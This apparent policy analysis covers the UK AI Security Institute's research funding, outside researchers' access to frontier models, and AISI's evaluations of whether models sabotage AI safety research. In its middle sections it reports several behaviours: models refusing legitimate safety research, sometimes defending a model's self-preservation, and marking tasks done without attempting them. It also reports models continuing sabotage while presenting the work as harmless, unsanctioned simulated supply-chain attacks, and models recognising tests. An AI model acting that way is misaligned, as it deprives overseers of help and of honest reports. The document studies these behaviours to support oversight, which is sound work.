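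Restrictions on publication are another risk. AISI decides them case by case, depending on the project and its funding source, and it advised applicants to check with the funder before releasing results. It seems to have been thinking mainly of private investors, since a start-up may want to keep commercial information secret. AISI could make any restrictions clear by publishing who funded each project and whether that funder can delay or change a paper.

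The clearest conflict of interest is that Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board and LawZero, which he founded, received a grant. The UK AI Security Institute describes the advisers' job as guiding the fund's direction and research focus, which is different from choosing projects, and under its rules, reviewers consider conflicts of interest. In a field this small, a fund that excluded every organisation with links to an adviser would lose either good advisers or good applicants. But some personal interests would remain in the process even without company money.

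The medical evidence on company sponsorship is a reason for caution here too. The risk of bias is lower for much of the work the Alignment Project supports, such as a proof about how training can go wrong or a theory of what an AI system should remember, because such work does not evaluate any sponsor's product. The risk is higher for research such as ELLIS's, which may show that companies' safety tests are less reliable than they seem.

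The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading developers. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 organisations that shared more than $5 million. The fund's calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents, and AI-generated content, which are all problems that developers already face with current products. By contrast, the Alignment Project's grants for economics and mathematics suggest that public leadership influenced its agenda, even though some of its money came from companies.

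Refusing OpenAI's share of that money alone would have meant about 12 fewer projects. Any bias the money introduces is hard to measure but probably small for most of these projects, so accepting the money seems reasonable as long as AISI keeps control of project selection and makes the publication terms public.

### Whether AISI should be a funder

In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued that AISI should focus on work where it adds something unique and should not become a research funder. They mentioned funding only in part of a sentence, as an example of how the institute might overstretch its technical staff, whom they consider its most critical asset.

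The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was funding research before the Alignment Project. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 for research on protecting infrastructure and other systems that society depends on. Its *AISI Challenge Fund* offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research that would not happen without the fund's support. That condition is central to premise 5 but is not among the Alignment Project's five criteria.

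The worry about staff time is fair. Sponsors had to screen 800 applications and then help 101 applicants improve their proposals. If each of the 60 projects has a monthly call with its sponsor, AISI's researchers have about three calls every working day, on top of reading reports. They could otherwise be testing models that few people outside the companies can see. Losing a few people can also put the whole programme at risk. Resolution, which hired several of them, has since received $160 million from Coefficient Giving (Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*), more than four times the value of the fund.

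But AISI has knowledge that an ordinary grant agency would struggle to match. Its staff know which problems come up in tests of unreleased models and can tell a mathematician which assumptions would make a proof relevant to real systems. A general research council might fund excellent mathematics that has little to do with alignment. OpenAI cited AISI's expert review and experience of running research programmes as reasons for sending its money there.

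AISI's researchers need not do all the work to keep most of this benefit. Coalition members already share some of the work. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that the research organisation CIFAR is paying for four of the Canadian researchers' projects through its own programme, and Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer OpenAI's grant. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science and also a partner, could handle contracts, payments and routine reports, while AISI set the research questions and judged the shortlist.

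Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose something similar for research on verifying AI systems and tracing what AI agents do. They want AISI to develop the agenda with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency and to help decide its priorities. Their disagreement with the Alignment Project may therefore be mainly about who should manage the grants. AISI's advice is most useful for choosing projects and occasionally discussing problems with them, and its scientists can do both without checking monthly invoices.

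## What each level of model access lets an outsider find out

Only the developer can give outside researchers access to a model it keeps private, even if they have grants and GPUs. It may let them do no more than send prompts to the finished product, or it may let them test the model before release, retrain it, inspect its internal activity and read records of how staff trained it.

The level of access matters a lot when researchers study whether a model behaves differently when some part of its processing treats a task as a test, whether or not the model writes this down. If its behaviour does differ, a good test result may reveal little about ordinary use. To find out, researchers have to measure the behaviour, determine or control whether the model treats the task as a test, and compare cases that are otherwise alike.

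### How researchers came to classify access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gave that name to the middle ground between publishing a model and keeping it entirely private. The model runs on the developer's own servers and people use it remotely, so the developer can block dangerous uses and prevent unauthorised changes.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) investigated what model access safety researchers would need. They divided access into five kinds: sampling from a model (sending prompts and reading the outputs), fine-tuning it (training it further), inspecting its internals, modifying those internals while it runs, and obtaining related material such as training data and checkpoints.

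They also sorted 66 safety papers by the models the researchers used. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied the company's own models. Academics had that kind of access for only one of their 18 papers, and most of the others used open-source models or public interfaces. None of the 19 alignment papers relied on a public interface. Eleven used internal models, eight used open-source ones, and about three-quarters involved fine-tuning. By contrast, five of the 15 evaluation papers used only an interface.

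Bucknall and Trager's sample of papers suggests that alignment research usually needs more access to a model than sending prompts and reading replies. The sample can't also be used to measure the companies' share of that research, because they began with papers from five AI organisations and added papers that cited them. They also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all mainly at universities, said access often decided whether a project went ahead, and one said their laboratory had "settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". Academics seem to have adapted to limited access much as they have to limited compute.

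*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classifies access using terms from software testing. With black-box access, an outsider can only send prompts and read outputs. With white-box access, they can also inspect the model's weights and internal activity and retrain it. Grey-box access is anything in between. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how the developer built, tested and uses the model.

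Their main argument is that black-box tests can show that a fault exists but not that it is absent, because nobody can try every input. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what each group wants to hear. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare answers to a sample of prompts. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a simple program to predict the user's politics from the chatbot's internal activity. If the program fails, the chatbot probably isn't tracking the user's politics. That failure is stronger evidence than any number of balanced answers, but it isn't proof, because a better program might succeed.

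### Seven levels of access

The table lists seven levels of access, roughly from the easiest to obtain to the hardest. Developers can grant them in other combinations. Open-weight models don't follow this order, since anyone can retrain one without knowing what data its developer used.

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Does the released product agree with users' false beliefs? | Does its good behaviour come from the model or from the filters around it? |
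| Pre-deployment access | Does the new model have a fault that should delay its release? | Which stage of training caused the fault? |
| Safeguards-off access | Does the model attempt harmful actions that filters would normally block? | Was a harmful action deliberate or a mistake? |
| Unedited reasoning traces | Does the model plan one thing and tell the user another? | Does the written reasoning reflect what really produced the answer? |
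| Permission to retrain | How easily does further training undo good behaviour? | What changed inside the model? |
| White-box access | Does the model assert things that it internally represents as false? | Why did it learn to do so? |
| Training data and internal use | Did the developer train the model on material resembling the test? | How will the model behave in a situation nobody has yet seen? |

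With only a public interface, researchers can give a model the same task twice, once worded like an exam and once like ordinary work. They have reason to worry if the model behaves worse on the ordinary version, but equally good behavior doesn't rule out a problem, because the model may have taken both for tests. Asking the model whether it did is not reliable, since its answer may be wrong or dishonest.

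*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access carries less risk than deeper access, and the paper argues that its results are certain to match how the system would behave in practice. This argument assumes that the system behaves the same way in an audit as in use, which is reasonable for a program that scores loan applications, but a model that notices it is being tested may behave differently.

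Even this level can carry legal risks for outsiders. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US government agency NTIA, warns that researchers could face claims for breaking a company's terms of service. Some commenters proposed a safe harbour, a rule that would protect research into AI risks from such claims.

Pre-deployment access does not make the experiment any more conclusive, but it means the developer can still fix the model or delay its release.

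Safeguards-off access lets researchers test a model without its filters affecting the results. A filter might block a realistic request for malicious code but allow the same request when it looks like an exam question, and a researcher could mistake this for a difference in the model's own behaviour. With "safeguards off", the developer may switch off the filters around an unchanged model, or it may supply a "helpful-only" version that it never trained to refuse harmful requests. A helpful-only version is useful for finding out what a model could do, but it has different weights, so its behaviour cannot establish how the public version behaves.

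Reasoning traces let researchers compare runs in which the model mentions that it may be in a test with runs in which it doesn't. This is the first level of access that gives direct evidence of how the model interprets the task. The evidence is imperfect, because a model may recognise a test without writing so, or mention the possibility and then dismiss it. The comparison can also mislead, because tasks that make a model more likely to mention a test may also make it more likely to misbehave. A difference in behaviour between the two groups may therefore come from the tasks themselves.

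Researchers who can retrain the model can try to change what it believes. They might train one copy on documents saying that tasks of this kind are real, train another on unrelated documents of the same length, and give both the same test. If only the first copy behaves worse, its belief that the task was real probably caused the worse behavior.

White-box access allows a more direct experiment without retraining. Researchers look for a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes tests from real tasks, weaken it while the model works, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. For comparison, they weaken an unrelated pattern by the same amount. Anthropic's work on features showed that changing such patterns can alter a model's behaviour. It is still hard to know what the pattern represents. It might represent "the stakes are high" rather than "this is a test", since the two often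 occur together.

Information about training and internal use lets outsiders check whether a model's test results reflect its real behavior. Training data can show whether the model was trained on descriptions of the tests. Records of internal use show what tasks a company's staff give the model and how it behaves outside staged tests. Outsiders have had some access of this kind. Anthropic gave METR evidence beyond the published text when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. In July 2026, UK AISI described early lessons from trying to defeat the monitors that frontier developers use internally. But even complete records could not rule out that a model behaves well only until it is confident it won't be caught.

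### What evaluators receive

Most outside evaluators have the levels of access near the bottom of the table. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that they usually get black-box access, limited information, and days rather than weeks to work. The paper classifies pre-deployment access, safeguards-off access and reasoning traces as black-box, because evaluators still see only what the model writes.

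The length of access matters as much as its depth. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that specialises in testing models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but can seldom design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

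Outsiders sometimes get very little information about a model. When METR evaluated one of OpenAI's models, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. This gave METR some information, but METR could not check the internal results for itself.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and others, reports that evaluators rarely if ever receive training data, chains of thought, model internals or even basic documentation. It names AISI and CAISI as examples of evaluators with deeper access. Consistent with this, AISI promises reasoning traces from several developers in a job advertisement for its Model Transparency team. But these arrangements depend on each developer's consent, and AISI's access lapsed for 17 days in 2026.

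### AISI's test for research sabotage

AISI's alignment tests show what a public institute can do with some of this access. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI company. A model that did so could weaken the safeguards on its successors without staff noticing.

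Souly and colleagues built the test on Petri, the open-source tool that Anthropic's automated researchers also used. In Petri, one model acts as the evaluator, in this case Sonnet 4.5. It writes instructions for the model under test, plays the user, and makes up the results when that model tries to run a program or open a file. If the tested model refuses or writes that it may be in a test, the evaluator can go back to an earlier point and try another approach.

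The standard version of Petri often produced unrealistic situations, such as suspiciously convenient tools. AISI therefore built a closer imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, by studying the requests it sends to Anthropic's servers. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a record from each version and had to choose which looked more like a test, it picked the one from the original Petri 74% of the time.

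Each scenario combined four factors:

- the purpose of the research, such as reducing a model's tendency to preserve itself or improving its mathematics
- the method, such as writing training data or choosing a monitor
- whether the research would change the model under test or a different one
- whether the model worked alone or with a user

Souly and colleagues reported their main results for five groups of scenarios. Changing one factor at a time let them see which factors affected behaviour.

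They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but people who read a sample of them found that the model had made a reasonable but not optimal choice, probably because it had misunderstood the task.

However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help. Opus 4.1 refused much less, and GPT-5 hardly at all. The purpose of the research affected refusals most, while a threat to the model had no overall effect. In some refusals, the model defended a model's self-preservation or its freedom to report wrongdoing. In others, it objected to helping train itself, or said people at Anthropic should approve such a large change first. When working alone, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often marked a task as finished without attempting it, though they sometimes complied after two or three reminders.

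The refusals also occurred outside the test. An AISI researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to help edit transcripts so that models being tested would report that they were in real use. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher explained in writing why the work mattered, and the early Opus 4.5 refused even then. An open refusal is much less dangerous than secret sabotage, because staff can see it and do the work another way. But a company that relied on these models for safety research would have lost their help on some of the research meant to limit the models' own autonomy.

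Souly and colleagues also measured how often the models mentioned that they might be in a test. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases when it answered without a separate reasoning step and 17.1% when it reasoned first. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but AISI could not see GPT-5's reasoning, and GPT-5 also writes less while using tools, so it may have noticed the test without AISI being able to tell. Without reasoning traces, outsiders can miss signs that a model suspects it is being tested.

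In another experiment, the three Claude models compared records of AISI's own Claude Code use with simulations of similar tasks. Opus 4.5 did best, but it identified the simulation only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios had convincing surroundings but were much easier to spot because of the tasks themselves, which the models often described as more sensitive and higher-stakes than the real work.

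A model's suspicion that it is being tested may not invalidate the test. Souly and colleagues argue that the model's behaviour in the test is still a fair guide if a real task of the same kind would make it equally suspicious. That is plausible for a model's first day of safety research at a company, but less reassuring for its hundredth day, when it may have good evidence that the work is real.

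The study does not establish whether the models behave differently when they think someone is testing them. None of them sabotaged anything, whether or not they suspected a test, so the results would look the same if they were reliably well behaved or if they were behaving well because they had noticed the test.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge this problem and three others. A model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident of escaping notice, or only after a trigger they did not try. They covered a limited range of research tasks, and they did not test for other dangers, such as a model corrupting data or influencing a company's decisions.

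Much of this work did not require privileged access. Petri is public, any user of Claude Code can study the requests it sends, and a university could collect its own records of real use. A university with enough money for queries could also have run the sabotage scenarios on Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 through public interfaces.

A university could not have tested Opus 4.5 before release or read the Claude models' full reasoning. AISI used an earlier checkpoint of Opus 4.5 to help choose research topics that might provoke unusual behaviour. AISI had to use the released Opus 4.5 for one comparison because the early version was unavailable. It expected this to make little difference because the two had given very similar results on other measures of test awareness. A university might therefore have reached many of the same conclusions about Opus 4.5 later, but it would have missed the chance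 to warn Anthropic before release and would have known less about how often the model suspected it was being tested.

UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports that AISI worked with Anthropic on these evaluations. That collaboration is a reason to check such favourable results independently, which outsiders can now do for the released models.

### Two later studies

*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* expands UK AISI's test for newer Claude models. It covers 297 scenarios and four models: pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, plus Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. None of them began sabotaging research unprompted. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help, so the earlier problem with refusals had largely disappeared, although this does not show that Anthropic fixed it because of AISI's findings.

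A new part of the test gave each model a record of work in which sabotage had already begun, then let the model continue the work. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 never did. This situation may be rare in real use, but it could arise when one AI agent takes over a task from another.

AISI also compared the models' reasoning with what they told the user in cases where the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it. In 65% of these cases, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know why the rate was so much higher for Mythos Preview. Someone who could read only the final outputs could not have made this comparison. All four models could still distinguish the scenarios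 from real use when AISI asked them to.

In the other study, from September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on.

Simulations cannot show how often the model would do this in ordinary use. But nobody had authorised the attacks, so the result is evidence about the model's alignment as well as its cyber skill. Premise 5 requires this kind of finding, although OpenAI may have seen the same behaviour in its own tests. Access without safeguards is valuable for tests like this because a filter that stops an attack can also hide the model's tendency to attempt it.

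### Why developers limit access, and what can be done

Developers have some good reasons for refusing deeper access. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, consulted evaluators, security specialists and AI companies about the risks. Its paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), lists seven, including theft of the model, stolen login details and accounts that stay open after a test ends. Google supported the project, which did not consider access by government regulators.

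A thief with a model's weights could run it without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. The main technical safeguard is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and let evaluators send their experiments there. The National Deep Inference Fabric already runs remote experiments this way on open-weight models. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, because evaluators can run almost any analysis without being able to copy the model.

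This works only if the developer also controls which results leave the servers. Part of a model's calculation consists of multiplying a list of numbers, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*:

*y* = *Wx*

If *x* contains 1,000 numbers, an evaluator who sees both *x* and *y* for 1,000 suitably different inputs can solve for every weight in the table. Developers would therefore have to refuse some requests, and Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes about them. Evaluators could also work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site.

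Outside access can expose trade secrets even if nobody steals the weights. The probabilities a model gives to possible next words can reveal details of its size and design, and a description of its training data could help a competitor. To limit this risk, developers can let evaluators write and correct their tests on a mock version of the model, then run the finished tests on the real one. They can also remove secrets from documents before sharing them and record who opens each file.

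Contracts can forbid evaluators to disclose what they learn. This matters most for firms that test several companies' models, because their staff may carry ideas from one company to another. Casper and colleagues reply that developers' own employees may be a greater risk, since developers regularly recruit from one another. If a confidentiality agreement covers test results as well as trade secrets, the evaluator can no longer publish independently, so the contract should specify which findings the company cannot block.

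Misuse is the main objection to safeguards-off access. An evaluator could use an unfiltered model to plan a cyberattack, or accidentally leak prompts that defeat the filters. Developers can vet evaluators, record what they do, close their accounts on a fixed date and share the most dangerous material only with organisations that have strong security. A university department with many short-term staff may find these conditions much harder to meet than a public institute would.

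Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers can probably manage these risks, but base this mostly on practice in other industries. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how different kinds of access affect the risk of theft as a research question. A sensible approach would be to start with controlled access for a few trusted groups and extend it if the safeguards work.

Deeper access also takes up the developer's staff time. Employees have to build the secure interface, answer questions and supervise the work, and few of them may know how. Shared standards would save companies and evaluators from negotiating new terms every time, and one employee could act as the main contact.

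A longer test may also delay a release. Twenty business days is about four weeks, which matters to a developer whose best model is only about four months ahead of free ones. The model may change during those weeks, so evaluators could test a version the company never releases. They can avoid some of the delay by preparing their tests on an earlier checkpoint, as AISI did with Opus 4.5, and repeating the most important ones on the final model.

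## Who decides whether a public institute gets access

An institute needs permission to test an unreleased model. That permission usually comes from the developer, but it may come from a legislature or, as Britain learned in September 2026, from the government of the country where the developer is based. Who grants it affects the institute's independence, because staff will find it harder to publish an awkward result about somebody who can cut off their access.

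### Four bases for access

Access can rest on the developer's goodwill, on a contract, on a law, or on the permission of the developer's home government.

| Basis | Who can end the access | What an institute risks by publishing something unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | The developer, at any time and without giving a reason | Not getting the next model |
| Contract | The developer, when the contract ends or if the institute breaks its terms | Redactions, a dispute over what was confidential, or no renewal |
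| Law | Legislators or a court | Grudging cooperation and lawsuits over trade secrets, but probably not the access itself |
| Home government's permission | That government | Losing access to every developer in the country at once |

AISI relies on the goodwill of the main developers because its agreements with them are voluntary. Even a long and detailed agreement depends on goodwill if the company can withdraw from it. A contract gives an institute more certainty while it lasts, but it also lets the developer restrict what the institute may publish. An institute with a legal right of access doesn't need the company's goodwill, but it still depends on ministers, who can cut its budget or change the law.

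A company's home government can override all of these. A company that has promised a foreign institute access to a model, even by contract, will probably break that promise if its own government tells it to. The institute therefore has to avoid offending that government, which may see the developers as national assets. This matters a great deal to AISI because the leading closed models belong to American companies.

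### Britain's access in September and October 2026

Well before September, the US government had begun to control who could use the strongest models. Earlier in 2026 it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In July, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that organisations now needed the government's approval for early access to Anthropic's Mythos or to OpenAI's equivalent programme. The White House called participation voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

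Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations when it announced the model. It said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad (enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a September letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI did not have the model. He also wrote that AISI still saw some of the world's most capable models before release and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

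On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. CNA describes Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model.

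There is a sensible case for this. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, a government will want to fix its own systems before more people can use it. A day earlier, Australian officials had disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. The request was reportedly for a delay, not a ban. But an institute that has to wait for another government's review may get the model too late for a pre-deployment test to be useful.

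Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, citing an article in the Telegraph. That figure counts from Politico's report to the Telegraph's on 11 October. The White House must have made its request before Politico heard of it, so the interruption may have been longer. AISI may have missed very little if neither company had a new model ready to share. But at the wrong moment, a gap that long could use up all the time available for a test. It contained 11 full working days, which is longer than AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and over half of the 20 working days that the European code of practice treats as appropriate.

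On 12 October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". After talks with the Americans, he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the newest models, but he added that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express). Gemini is Google's model, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his one example does not show that either of those companies had started sharing new models again.

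Named people or companies have confirmed that AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1 in September, that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and that it was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October. Only unnamed officials have described the White House request, but it is probably real, because one of them, a British official, confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. In its public statement, the British government mentioned only its close work with the US and the companies, and as of mid-October ministers had not confirmed any wider loss of access. The evidence that access returned is weaker still, and it does not show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

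Premise 4 is therefore weaker for model access than for grants and computing. AISI had spent three years building trust with the developers, but it had no such agreement to rely on with the government that reportedly made the request.

### The European Union's legal powers

The European Union's AI Act gives it a legal right of access to general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of task. Article 91 lets the European Commission require a provider to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check that it complies with the Act. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The office can demand access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

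A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

The Commission can use Article 92 only if the information it has received is not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. The second ground leaves some room for alignment research. The code of practice that accompanies the Act counts loss of human control as a systemic risk, so the AI Office's experts could plausibly test whether a model deceives the people supervising it.

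But the experts would work for an enforcement body and under its duties of confidentiality. A university could not use Article 92 to get access for its own study. These powers are therefore mainly for compliance, and they support research only when it helps the Commission decide whether a model is dangerous or a company is breaking the rules.

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers vetted by a national regulator can get data from the largest online platforms to study systemic risks. The EU's AI Act gives them no similar right to a model's weights or reasoning traces.

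The AI Act also exempts most research and development on a model before the company puts it on the European market. The Commission may therefore have no authority over a model that Anthropic offers only to American organisations. If so, European law would not have helped AISI's European counterparts get access to Mythos 5.1, and goodwill did not help AISI get it either.

It is unclear whether the Commission has used either article yet. The AI Office can hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with a company before sending a formal request, so early enforcement could happen without the public knowing.

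### CAISI's agreements

CAISI, the American institute, also works by voluntary agreement. In August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. Later that year, it worked with AISI to test OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

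The agreements have produced useful results. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. This was security testing rather than alignment research, but it shows that a developer can benefit from letting a government institute look for faults.

CAISI has an advantage over AISI because it is part of the US government, which reportedly decides who else can see the models. A company that wants approval to share a model more widely has good reason to cooperate with CAISI, even if no law requires it.

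The same position may put CAISI under political pressure. President Trump wants American companies to stay ahead of China, and a CAISI report that embarrassed one of them could annoy the administration as well as the company. In September 2025, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The institute could download the weights without DeepSeek's permission and had little reason to fear a complaint from the White House. We cannot tell from that case how CAISI would handle an equally bad result for an unreleased American model.

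### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These embedded evaluators would work inside each company, see its internal systems and talk to its staff, while remaining employed by another organisation.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this could be better than a test shortly before release. Companies use their models internally long before the public does, and a misaligned model could do serious harm in that time, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. An outsider with only the finished model can't check those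 procedures. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November and linked the programme to its promise of independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies had signed in September (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The blogger thezvi collected the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

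| Organisation | What it examines | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that its monitors may have missed | A broader test of the monitors depends on further agreement |
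| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December, with a longer follow-up planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |

This is deeper access than most outside evaluators get. Apollo Research was to receive code, datasets and the results of reinforcement-learning runs, including the models' rewards and available reasoning. It could also send prompts to intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

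The assessors' access is still well short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Even Apollo Research had to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with anyone the company had not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that there were no standards yet for this kind of work, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

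The contracts also limit what the assessors can publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish any results about such models. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of other non-public information. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public might not find out if Transluce discovered that an internal model was deceiving its supervisors.

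Some terms do protect independence. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce will also publish which of its requests for more access OpenAI refused. OpenAI cannot demand that Apollo Research remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If Apollo Research learns something from an employee and cannot establish it independently, it can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can tell readers if OpenAI declines.

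The dispute over scope began almost immediately. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, including internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, but received a narrower assignment. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed objected that the rules would make it easy for the company to hide what it wanted. They had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI had reportedly dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Fair or not, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious about speaking to assessors.

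By 4 December, Apollo Research was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). An OpenAI employee replied that this part was the whole training run of the company's next frontier model (Elbadil, *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق*, 2026). Even if the employee is right, a study of one training run cannot show how OpenAI's other models behave when staff use them, which Apollo Research had also planned to investigate.

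Less is public about Anthropic's arrangements. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company already works with evaluators who have internal access, but it is hard to say without knowing the terms whether their access is closer to an employee's than that of OpenAI's assessors.

The contracts of OpenAI's four assessors are useful examples for public institutes, although none of the four is one. The contracts put the restrictions in writing and let the assessors explain them to readers. AISI could ask for the same right in its own agreements.

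### Whether dependence softens findings

An institute that needs a company's goodwill may soften its findings even if the company never threatens it. Staff know that their most valuable work depends on seeing the next model, and this can bias their small decisions much as a salary can bias a company's own researchers. For example, they might report a problem privately and leave the company to announce the fix. Each such choice may have a good reason, and outsiders never see the findings as first drafted. This is the usual form of the capture argument, in which an institution comes to serve those it is supposed to examine.

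AISI's record gives some evidence against it. After AISI published its finding that two Claude models often refused to help with safety research, Anthropic gave it pre-release versions of newer models. AISI then published more worrying results for one of them, Mythos Preview. In September 2026, the month when the White House request became public, AISI reported GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations, even though it had a very strong reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

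Anthropic's later decision not to share Mythos 5.1 doesn't look like retaliation, because the company withheld the model from every organisation outside the United States. But none of AISI's published findings is known to have delayed a major release, so there is no public evidence of whether a company would keep giving AISI access after a finding that cost it months of sales.

The clearest example is the British government's caution about Washington. After Politico's report, officials played down the effect on AISI, and ministers avoided saying whether it had lost access. They may have been acting diplomatically, since publicly criticising the White House could have made the problem harder to solve. But their response left Parliament and the public unsure whether AISI could do one of its main jobs, while the government was presenting it as a world leader.

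AISI's letter of 29 November to the prime minister was much blunter. The Straits Times quotes its warning that the prospect of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The letter shows that AISI can give ministers bad news and that ministers will sometimes publish it. It is weaker evidence about company pressure, because a general warning does not embarrass any one developer. Amodei and Altman also published similar warnings on the day the letter came out.

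Apollo Research, a nonprofit, publicly criticised OpenAI while its staff still depended on the company for access. This was probably easier because Apollo's contract gave it the right to explain the limits on its work. Whether OpenAI invites Apollo back will be a more informative test.

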